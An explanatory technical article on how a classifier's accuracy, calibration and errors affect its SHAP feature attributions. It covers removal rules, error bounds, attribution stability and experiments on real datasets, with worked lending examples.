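# How a classifier's accuracy affects its SHAP attributions

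## What does a SHAP value measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. It divides a prediction, such as an 80% risk that a loan applicant will default, among input features such as low savings and a missed payment. Each feature's share is its attribution, or SHAP value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, building on a game-theory rule for sharing winnings that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Banks and hospitals now use SHAP to justify or review decisions, and scientists use it to look for the factors behind an outcome. SHAP values must be right about different things for these uses, and a more accurate model does not help all of them equally.

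A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, usually by computing a probability for each class and applying a cut-off such as 50%. Test accuracy is the fraction of correct decisions on cases not used in training. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are positive) and recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds). It is more informative than accuracy when one class is rare. For example, if 5% of applicants default, a model that predicts that nobody will default is 95% accurate but finds no defaulters. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out positive. SHAP usually divides up the probability or its log-odds, not the yes-or-no decision, so poor calibration makes the numbers it divides unreliable even when accuracy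 is good.

Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through successive layers of simple units with adjustable weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no built-in assumption about which inputs are neighbours. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along neighbouring inputs, which suits images and sensor signals. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) uses a CNN to distinguish walking from sitting in smartphone recordings. A Transformer computes how much weight each element of its input should give every other element, then combines their information using those weights. On tabular data, the main alternative to neural networks is the tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

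### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule is easiest to follow as a question of pay. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee deserves, compare the profit with and without that employee for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. In SHAP the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit. Write $v(S)$ for the model's prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $d$ for the number of features in the full set $D$. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

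$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ when all the features arrive in random order.

Take a classifier that estimates default risk from two yes-or-no features, low savings and a missed payment. Its output is 0.10 when neither applies, 0.30 for low savings alone, 0.40 for a missed payment alone and 0.80 for both. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common, and that the applicant in question has both. With nothing known, the best summary of the model is its average output, $v(\varnothing) = 0.40$. This is the base value. Knowing only about the low savings gives the average of 0.30 and 0.80, which is 0.55; knowing only about the missed payment gives the average of 0.40 and 0.80, which is 0.60. Two features can arrive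 in two orders, so each difference has weight one half:

$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 - 0.40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.60) = 0.175$$

$$\phi_{\text{payment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 - 0.40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.55) = 0.225$$

The two attributions add up to 0.40, the difference between the base value and the prediction of 0.80. Part of that difference is a joint effect, because the two features together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula divides this joint effect evenly between the features, but a single number per feature does not show this split.

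For every model, SHAP attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", which can mislead here because it refers to the match between explanation and model and holds even for a classifier that guesses. Attributions are also linear in the model. With the same reference data and the same treatment of missing features, the attributions of an average of two models are the average of their attributions. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, relies on this to explain each tree separately and add up the results. Linearity also means that an error in the model's output carries over to the attributions. It holds for whichever output SHAP explains, but not across a conversion from log-odds to probability.

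Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values both give zero to absent features and satisfy consistency. Consistency means that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem determines the attributions only once someone has defined $v(S)$, and neither the theorem nor the formula includes the true outcome, such as whether the applicant went on to default.

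### Removing a feature

The term $v(S)$ is difficult to compute because most models cannot run with an input missing. The unknown values have to be replaced, and the rule for choosing the replacements (feature removal) affects the resulting SHAP value. There are three common rules.

Baseline removal substitutes fixed values, such as zeros or averages, which is simple but somewhat arbitrary. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model has sex as an input and zero as the baseline. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, even though the man and the prediction are the same. Marginal removal draws the missing values from a reference dataset (the "background" data), ignoring the known values, and averages the resulting predictions. Conditional removal also averages predictions, but only over values that could plausibly occur with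 the known ones. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), which presents a method for models of survival over time, marginal SHAP concerns what the model would predict after an intervention on a feature, while conditional SHAP concerns what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature value.

A second classifier shows how much this matters. It outputs 0.80 for applicants who have missed a payment and 0.20 for those who haven't, regardless of their savings. Half of all applicants have low savings, half have missed a payment, and 80% of those with low savings have also missed a payment. For an applicant with low savings and a missed payment, the attributions are as follows.

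| Removal rule | Base value | Low savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (good savings, no missed payment) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Under conditional removal, learning that savings are low raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 0.68, because applicants with low savings have usually missed a payment too. SHAP attributes half of that rise to savings, although the output does not depend on savings. Marginal and conditional removal gave the same result in the earlier example because its two features were independent, which real features seldom are. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only under independence.

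Both removal rules have problems. Marginal removal feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with a toddler's weight, so the attributions depend partly on how the model behaves where it had no training data. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that two models with identical predictions on every realistic input can therefore receive different marginal attributions. Conditional removal avoids the impossible combinations but requires distributions that nobody knows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average over matching people rests on very few cases, perhaps only one. Analysts therefore estimate the distributions with another model, whose errors are hard to check.

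The term "SHAP values" is used for both conditional and marginal forms, partly because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then assumed independent features to make them computable, which amounts to marginal removal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional form as standard in the field. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two of the most familiar algorithms, among those that use marginal removal. Readers therefore need to know which form was computed, and the term alone doesn't specify it.

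### Approximation and global importance

The formula uses every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP works for any model. It samples subsets, records the prediction for each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the attributions. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to calculate attributions directly. DeepSHAP passes differences from reference inputs backwards through a neural network, applying a simplified rule at each layer.

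These shortcuts differ in their errors. According to Chen and colleagues, KernelSHAP is right on average but varies from run to run, while DeepSHAP gives the same answer each time but with a systematic error. TreeSHAP with marginal removal, which works only on tree models, has neither fault for a given reference dataset. A second version of TreeSHAP estimates conditional attributions from the share of training cases that follow each branch. It is repeatable but only approximate, and it was the default when *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented the algorithm. When a study compares a neural network's attributions with those of a tree ensemble, some of the difference may therefore come from the algorithms that computed them.

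Most published SHAP results rank features by global importance, which is the average of a feature's absolute attributions over many cases. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call such averages "makeshift" because the underlying methods were not designed to give an overall view of a model. Averaging absolute values discards the sign, so a feature that always raises the predicted risk can tie with one that raises it for some people and lowers it for others. It also combines the size of an effect with its frequency, so a feature that shifts the prediction by 0.50 for one person in a hundred, and by nothing for the rest, has the same global importance (0.005) as one that shifts everyone's prediction by 0.005. In a mortality model for 14,407 Americans, Lundberg and colleagues found medical measurements with low global importance that mattered a great deal for particular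 individuals. The usual ranking also doesn't indicate uncertainty or stability, as *$\phi$-Table* (2025) observes.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about how to remove features because they disagree about what an attribution should describe. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that marginal and conditional removal serve different purposes. An attribution is true to the model when it correctly describes what the trained model computes, and true to the data when it matches how the features relate to the outcome in the world.

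A small demonstration on real data has the same form as the second loan classifier above. The team fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal removal gave it no attribution. Conditional removal gave it a share of the attribution because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs. That share is wrong as an account of the model's arithmetic, but it might be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a stand-in for a feature that its builders deliberately left out.

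For the case where truth to the model matters, the team fitted a logistic regression to loans from the LendingClub platform and imagined rejected applicants who want to lower their predicted risk. They replaced each applicant's features with the population average one at a time, in the order that SHAP ranked them. Following the ranking from marginal removal lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This result is almost built into the test, because in a linear model the marginal attribution of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds drop when the feature moves to its average. The test illustrates well what marginal attributions are for, but it is weak evidence that they would guide a real applicant, whose savings and debts do not change one at a time.

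In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then counted how many of the 40 each SHAP ranking recovered. They first fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal recovered more of the true genes than marginal removal at every position in the ranking, and both did better than chance. They then kept marginal removal but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. This also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso with marginal removal, and it took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

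Changing the model can therefore affect attributions in much the same way as changing the removal rule. Marginal attributions described both linear models correctly, but the lasso's were a poorer guide to the biology because the lasso had dropped informative genes. The experiment covers only linear models and a simulated linear response, and conditional removal could perform worse when features are not normally distributed, as it assumes. Still, the experiment shows that correctly calculated SHAP values can be faithful to the model without being faithful to the data.

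Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. An attribution meant to describe the world needs both, so a faithful explanation of an inaccurate model can still mislead. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also warns that variable importance from an inaccurate model need not reflect the process behind the data. Murdoch and colleagues consider average test accuracy too coarse a check on predictive accuracy. They also want to know whether errors concentrate in one class and whether the model changes sharply when its training set shrinks a little.

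### What "unreliable" can mean

Complaints that SHAP is unreliable run together three different faults, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An attribution can misdescribe the model, however accurate the classifier is. KernelSHAP may have sampled too few subsets, DeepSHAP may have simplified too much, or conditional removal may have credited a feature that the output does not depend on. Correcting these errors requires a change to the SHAP calculation, such as more samples, an exact algorithm, or a removal rule that fits the purpose.

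An attribution can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the data. If a tree ensemble is trained on purely random labels, TreeSHAP with marginal removal will give exact attributions that sum to the model's output minus its baseline. They will still reveal nothing about the world, because the model has learned no real relationship between the features and the labels. We should expect this problem with a weak model, one whose predictions are far from the best that the features allow, and no refinement of SHAP can fix it.

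Finally, SHAP can produce different attributions for the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from German credit data, in which a Transformer-based classifier confidently rejects an applicant. One explanation ranked savings, employment history and credit duration highest. When only the explainer's settings were changed, the top three became checking account status, existing credit lines and credit history. Much of this variation comes from the random choice of background data and feature subsets, and an analyst can reduce it by using more of both.

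Retraining also makes attributions vary, and this variation is harder to interpret. Neural networks start from random weights and are trained on cases in random order, so two runs can produce models with nearly equal accuracy that use the features differently. This is called model multiplicity. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) divides descriptive accuracy into stability and "trueness", or closeness to the correct value. That division works well for repeated explanations of a fixed model but less well for retraining, because each set of attributions may be true to its own model. In that case, the attributions disagree because the models differ, and even a perfect explainer would show the disagreement.

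## How do a model's errors enter its attributions?

A classifier's errors enter its SHAP attributions additively. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability of a positive outcome for a case with features $x$, and let $f^*(x)$ be the true share of positive outcomes among such cases. No model using the same features can predict better than $f^*$. The error function $e(x) = f(x) - f^*(x)$ is positive where the model overstates the probability and negative where it understates it.

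SHAP starts from $v(S)$, an average of the model's output over replacement values for the features outside $S$. The model is the sum of $f^*$ and $e$, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so $v_f(S) = v_{f^*}(S) + v_e(S)$ for every set of features. The Shapley formula then only subtracts these values from one another and weights the differences. The split therefore carries through to the attributions:

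$$\phi_i(f, x) = \phi_i(f^*, x) + \phi_i(e, x).$$

A model's attributions equal those of the best possible predictor, $f^*$, plus those of the error function. SHAP software reports only the total. To separate the two parts, an analyst would have to know $f^*$, and could then use it instead of the model.

The error's attributions follow the same additivity rule as any others, so they sum to $e(x)$ minus the average error. SHAP therefore divides a wrong prediction among the features in the same way as a right one, and the attributions don't show that the prediction is wrong. Errors affect the attributions only when they vary with the features. If a model overstates every probability by 0.10, for example, no feature changes the error, so all of it goes into the base value.

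With conditional removal, $\phi_i(f^*, x)$ can be defined without reference to a model. The average of $f^*$ over cases that share certain feature values is the rate of positive outcomes among them, so the attributions of $f^*$ depend only on how often the outcome occurs in each group. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a matching result for regression. If the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise, then the function and the outcome have the same conditional attributions. This gives "true to the data" a precise meaning, but only for associations. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, stress that an ordinary predictive model can be used to answer only questions about association.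 Even the attributions of $f^*$ would not show what happens to an applicant who starts saving.

### When the identity holds

The identity requires SHAP to treat $f$, $f^*$ and $e$ in the same way. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which weights branches by their share of training cases, does not. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two decision trees that compute the same function through different sequences of splits. For a sizeable part of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree, while the marginal Shapley values were the same for both trees. Since the trees have the same error function, the difference in rankings comes from the removal rule's dependence on each tree's internal structure, not from accuracy. A study that compares the attributions of good and bad models therefore has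 to use a single removal rule that ignores how the models are built.

The list of features must also stay fixed for attributions to add up across models. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which conditional attributions seem not to add up. In nearly all of the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, and the attributions are for a rare case in which both are 5. The feature $y$ receives 22.5 for the function $y^2$ and 0 for the function $x$, but 13.25 for $x + y^2$. The mismatch arises because the example treats $y^2$ as a function of $y$ alone and $x$ as a function of $x$ alone. If both count as functions of $x$ and $y$, then $y$ receives 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25. A feature that a model ignores must therefore stay on the list when SHAP explains that model.

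### Weak models and hard tasks

Suppose a lender wants to predict default from two yes-or-no features. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and $x_2$ be 1 if the applicant has low savings. The features are independent, and each applies to half of all applicants. The true probability of default is $0.1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2$, and two models are trained to estimate it. The table gives the attributions for an applicant with both features.

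| Predictor | Probability of default | Accuracy | Missed payment | Low savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $0.1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | 80% | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Model A | $0.4 + 0.15x_1 + 0.05x_2$ | 80% | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Model B | $0.3 + 0.1x_1 + 0.3x_2$ | 60% | 0.050 | 0.150 |

Each attribution is half of the feature's coefficient, because knowing that a feature applies raises its value from the average of 0.5 to 1. All three predictors have a base value of 0.50.

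Model A has the highest possible accuracy on this task. Its probabilities fall on the same side of 50% as the true ones for all four kinds of applicant, so it makes the same decisions as the best possible predictor. Its attributions rank the features correctly but are only a quarter of the right size. The error function is $0.3 - 0.45x_1 - 0.15x_2$, which has attributions of −0.225 and −0.075. Adding these to the true attributions of 0.300 and 0.100 gives the figures in the table.

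Model B relies mainly on the wrong feature. Its error function contributes −0.25 to the missed payment's attribution and +0.05 to that of low savings, which reverses the ranking of the two features. A loan officer who saw only the output would find nothing odd, because the two attributions add up exactly to the difference between the predicted default risk of 70% and the base value of 50%.

Now suppose Model A's formula is correct, so that real default rates range only from 40% to 60%. Model A's output stays the same, but its attributions are now exactly right. Its accuracy falls to 57.5%, and no model could do better, because the features only weakly predict who will default. Attributions can therefore be exactly right at 57.5% accuracy and wrong by a factor of four at 80%.

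The error in a model's attributions depends on how far the model is from the best possible predictor, and accuracy measures that distance imperfectly. One reason is that accuracy only checks the predicted class, while SHAP usually divides a predicted probability among the features. Freiesleben and colleagues list the best predictor for each common loss. It is the most probable class when the loss only counts wrong decisions, as accuracy does, and the full set of class probabilities when the loss compares probabilities. A model can therefore have the best possible accuracy while the probabilities that SHAP divides are wrong.

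Log loss measures the quality of a model's predicted probabilities, penalising low probability given to what happened. On the original task it is 0.468 for the best possible predictor, 0.605 for Model A and 0.618 for Model B, so both models fall well short. But when Model A's formula gives the true probabilities, Model A is itself the best possible predictor, and its log loss is 0.681, higher than either model's on the original task. A poor log loss therefore has to be compared with the best attainable one, which the analyst of a real dataset does not know.

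A calibration check is more helpful here because it exposes the fault. On the original task, 90% of the applicants to whom Model A gives a 60% risk default. Multiplying each probability's distance from 50% by four would correct both the predictions and the attributions. But good calibration doesn't guarantee good attributions. The formula $0.4 + 0.2x_2$ is perfectly calibrated on the original task, because 40% of applicants with good savings default and 60% of those with low savings do. It still gives the missed payment, the more important feature, an attribution of zero.

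A small root-mean-square gap between model and truth guarantees nearly correct attributions, but the size of a large gap does not determine how the attributions will be wrong. Averaged over the four kinds of applicant, the gap is nearly equal for the two models, at 0.237 for Model A and 0.255 for Model B. Model A's error shrinks both features' effects in proportion, which preserves their ranking, while Model B's error moves weight from one feature to the other and reverses the ranking.

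Freiesleben and colleagues used a neural network to predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese school pupils, and examined how the expected grade varies with a pupil's grade in Portuguese. Their curve averages the network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade, so it is one of the $v(S)$ terms in conditional SHAP. They distinguish "model error", which comes from using the trained network in place of the best possible predictor, from "estimation error", which comes from averaging over limited data. Most of the uncertainty in the curve came from model error. It was greatest for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, where there were few pupils to learn from. Their confidence bands for model error assume that the learning method is right on average over many training sets, which they concede nobody can test. If every trained network makes the same mistake,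 the bands will be narrow but centred on the wrong values.

### How far an error can move the attributions

Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any input, then the Euclidean distance between their SHAP attributions for the same case is at most

$$2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the number of features.

Averaging cannot enlarge a difference, so $v(S)$ differs between the two models by at most $\varepsilon$ for every set $S$. Each attribution is a weighted average of terms of the form $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Both values in each term can shift by at most $\varepsilon$, so the attribution can shift by at most $2\varepsilon$. If all $d$ attributions shifted by that much, the overall distance would be $2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

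If one of the two models is the best possible predictor, the theorem bounds the error in the other's attributions. Model B differs from the truth by at most 0.3, so the bound is $2\sqrt{2} \times 0.3 = 0.849$. The distance between its attributions and the true ones is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.255$, less than a third of the bound.

The bound is loose partly because it assumes the worst case for every attribution at once. For the first attribution to shift by the full $2\varepsilon$, $v(S)$ would have to be too high by $\varepsilon$ for every set that contains the first feature and too low by $\varepsilon$ for every set that lacks it, or the reverse. The second attribution would require the same pattern for the second feature, which contradicts the first pattern, so no pair of models with two or more features can reach the bound. The bound also depends on the largest gap between the models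 anywhere, even if they agree almost everywhere else. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative.

They also derive a bound that uses the differences in $v(S)$ for all the subsets instead of only the largest possible difference. It multiplies the Euclidean norm of these differences by $\sqrt{2/d}$. For Model B, the four differences are 0, −0.25, 0.05 and −0.20, and the bound is 0.324, much closer to the true shift of 0.255. This bound becomes less useful as features are added, because the number of subsets doubles with each one. With ten features and the largest possible difference for every subset, it allows a shift of about $14\varepsilon$, while the first bound allows about $6\varepsilon$.

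Lin and colleagues prove that improving a model lowers the upper bound on its attribution error, but the error itself need not fall with each improvement. For example, the model that overstates every probability by 0.10 has perfect attributions, while a model with errors half as large will usually have imperfect ones if those errors vary with the features. Their conclusion that bringing a model closer to its correct form also brings its attributions closer to the correct ones is therefore slightly stronger than what they prove.

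For conditional removal, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the average error, without the factor $2\sqrt{d}$. Over the whole population, the root-mean-square error of the attributions, with all features taken together, is no larger than that of the model. The two errors are equal for Model B, at 0.255, because its features are independent and their effects add up.

This second result links attribution error to the Brier score, which an analyst can measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, coded as 0 or 1. It equals the model's mean squared distance from the best possible predictor plus a fixed amount that no model can avoid. On a given task, any real fall in the Brier score therefore lowers the upper limit on the average error of the conditional attributions, but a rise in accuracy need not.

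A theorem that only sets an upper limit does not show that attributions respond to large changes in a model, since a method that always returned zeros would satisfy it. Lin and colleagues tested this response by replacing the trained weights of neural networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the attributions with the originals after each step. For a network that predicts the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements, the correlation between the original and new SHAP attributions fell to nearly zero once all the weights were random. For two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Grad × Input, it remained around 0.5. They found similar patterns in three image-recognition networks. SHAP attributions thus follow what the model computes, even when its predictions are useless.

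### Inputs that never occur

In Lin and colleagues' theorem, the removal rule determines which inputs are considered when finding the largest difference between two models' outputs. Conditional removal considers only realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all of those must have the same attributions. Marginal and baseline removal also use combinations of feature values that never occur, so the models' disagreements on those combinations count too. Test data contain no such combinations, so no test score can limit those disagreements.

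The best possible predictor, $f^*$, is undefined for such inputs because applicants who cannot exist have no true default rate. With marginal removal, the identity still holds once someone chooses values of $f^*$ for the impossible combinations, but different choices give different "true" attributions. Marginal attributions therefore have clearly defined true values only where the combinations they use can occur, as in the two-feature lending example.

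Lin and colleagues illustrated the difference with four simulated features, the first two of which always had the same value. One logistic regression had coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1, so the models gave the same prediction for every case that could occur. Their conditional attributions were almost identical, while their marginal and baseline attributions could differ widely. When the researchers weakened the correlation between the first two features, the models began to disagree on realistic cases and the advantage of conditional removal shrank.

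Miroshnikov and colleagues show that a model's average error puts no general limit on its marginal attributions. Suppose two thermometers give standardised readings that differ by about 0.01, and a model's error is ten times the difference. The error is then usually around 0.1, because the readings almost cancel. Marginal removal changes one reading without the other, so they no longer cancel. The first then gets an attribution of ten times its value, and the second gets roughly the opposite. Both can easily exceed 10 in size. Attributions can be this large in a model that outputs log-odds, but not in one that outputs probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1.

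Conditional removal avoids this problem but introduces its own error because it relies on estimated distributions. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) divide this error into "observation bias", which comes from having too few cases, and "structural bias", which comes from assumptions that simplify the distribution. Reducing one tends to increase the other.

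One of their examples uses the model $10x_2$ and two independent features. Among 100 cases, a single outlier has $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. An analyst who estimates the average output for cases with $x_1 = 5$ has only the outlier to use, so the estimate is 10, while the true average is 0. $x_1$ therefore receives an attribution of about 5, half of the prediction, although the model does not use it. The error would occur even if $10x_2$ were exactly correct.

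### Stability across similar cases

Someone who reads an attribution usually assumes that it would be much the same for a similar case. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a doctor who receives a prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, with an attribution of −0.22 for age. The doctor would naturally assume that age has a similar attribution for other patients like this one.

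They show that attributions can be stable across similar patients only if the model itself is stable. A prediction is the base value plus the sum of the attributions, and the base value is the same for every patient. If each attribution $\phi_j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within a group of similar patients, the prediction cannot change by more than $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$ within that group. In practice, if a model with ten features gives two nearly identical patients risks that differ by 0.30, at least one attribution must differ by 0.03 or more, and no improvement to the SHAP calculation can prevent it. In one of their plots, age had a positive attribution for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and a negative one for others, even among patients of almost the same age.

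Attributions can change even when the prediction is stable, because changes in different features' attributions can cancel out. Marginal removal also combines a patient's values with those of other people, so the attributions depend on the model's behaviour far from that patient. Guaranteeing stable attributions therefore requires the model to be smooth over a wider range of inputs. Lin and colleagues prove that if the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, then marginal and baseline attributions change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit. The limit is higher for conditional removal, because the distribution of the missing features also shifts when the known ones change. Conditional attributions are therefore less well protected against changes in the input, although they are better protected against changes in the model.

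Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, had earlier proved a similar result that requires the model to be smooth only for most pairs of nearby cases. When they retrained a network on simulated data and limited how steeply its output could change, the SHAP values of neighbouring points became more similar in size and direction.

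Weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing amounts of it on the wine data and on images of handwritten digits, then added small random changes to the inputs. The attributions moved less as weight decay increased. The trend was similar when they used correlations, which ignore overall size, so the effect does not seem to come only from shrinking the attributions, as it does in Model A, whose attributions are a quarter of the right size and so vary a quarter as much.

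Test accuracy hardly changed with weight decay on the wine data, the digits or a standard set of small photographs, although large amounts reduced it on a set of larger photographs. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how stable their attributions are across similar cases. If the true probability changes smoothly but the model's output is jagged, the jaggedness is part of the model's error and also appears in the attributions. But if the true probability jumps, for example at the age when people become eligible for a treatment, a model with smooth attributions has missed the jump. Stable attributions also don't show that a model is accurate, since a model that gives everyone the same probability has attributions of zero in every case.

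Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much one set of attributions reveals about a model in an earlier theoretical paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity. SHAP values are not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. They become informative if the trees are shallow, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that the attributions are stable for similar inputs. The result covers every possible tree, including ones that no training method would produce, so it applies most directly to an outsider who sees only the explanation, such as a rejected applicant. A developer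 with access to the model can run it on similar cases and check whether the attributions hold.

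## What happens to attributions as accuracy falls?

Theory limits how much a model's errors can change its attributions, but only experiments can show the typical change. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Brian Liu and Madeleine Udell ran an early direct test on 25 real datasets, including one with 106 cases and 7 features and another with 6,598 cases and 170 features. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and trained classifiers on smaller and smaller samples of the rest, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy. At each sample size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement), trained models on each one and ranked the features. They grouped the results by F1 score into low (0.5–0.65), medium (0.65–0.8) and high (0.8–1.0) accuracy.

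One of the two scores for the rankings is top-three agreement, the share of runs whose top three features match the most frequent top three. If the most frequent top three appears in 40% of runs, at most 40% of runs can have found the true one. The score is therefore an upper limit on how often a method is right. It doesn't set a lower limit, because a method that always returned the same wrong features would score 100%.

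Rank agreement compares longer rankings by counting the swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one into the other. The distance between two rankings is that count divided by the number of pairs of features. Turning A, B, C into B, A, C takes one swap, and three features form three pairs, so the distance is one third. Liu and Udell gave more weight to swaps near the top, ignored features ranked below tenth, and rescaled the average distance so that identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score 0.

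On average, both scores rose with accuracy, for global rankings and for rankings of single predictions. At low accuracy, the best combination was SHAP with XGBoost, a tree ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. At high accuracy, logistic regression coefficients gave the most repeatable global rankings. For single predictions, SHAP did best with a random forest, which averages trees grown on different random samples.

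On the same models, SHAP's global feature rankings were more repeatable than those from impurity importance, which scores a feature by how well its splits separate the classes during training. For single predictions, SHAP always outperformed LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a case.

The experiment can't show that accuracy itself makes rankings repeatable, because the training samples shrink as accuracy falls. Small samples differ from one another more than large ones do, so the models trained on them also differ more. The F1 bands mix datasets too. On one dataset, logistic regression may fall in the low band and XGBoost in the medium band, so two methods' averages within a band can come from different data. The agreement scores don't correct for chance, although random rankings of 7 features agree on a top three far more often than random rankings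 of 170. A low F1 score may also reflect a hard task rather than a weak model.

Liu and Udell recommend XGBoost with SHAP as the best chance of a trustworthy interpretation when accuracy is low. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that this combination gives the most repeatable feature rankings, because the true rankings for these datasets are unknown.

### Accuracy and stability in cancer models

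Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared models trained on nearly equal amounts of data in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*. They used the activity of 2,000 genes to predict survival in 6,248 patients across 15 types of cancer. For each type, they trained 50 neural networks on different splits of the patients with that cancer.

The networks predicted survival rather than class labels, so their performance was measured with the C-index. This is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs where it is clear who that was. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The median was 0.622, so a typical network ordered fewer than two-thirds of these pairs correctly.

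They listed each network's 100 most important genes according to DeepSHAP, and did the same with five other methods. They measured stability with the Kuncheva index, which corrects the overlap between two lists for chance. Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 share five on average, which scores 0, while identical lists score 1. DeepSHAP was among the most stable methods. In lower-grade glioma, a slower-growing group of brain tumours, its median score was just over 0.41, or about 44 shared genes out of 100. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene at a time and measures how much performance drops, had a median of about 0.02 across the cancers, or roughly seven shared genes.

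In lower-grade glioma and endometrial cancer, where the networks predicted well, the correlation between C-index and stability was above 0.7. It was weaker or not statistically significant in colorectal, stomach and squamous lung cancer, where the networks predicted poorly. Noise in the C-index may explain part of this difference. Each test split contained only about 60 to 180 patients, so some networks scored better than others by luck. Where all 50 networks were close to guessing, luck may account for most of the variation in their scores, which would hide any link with stability.

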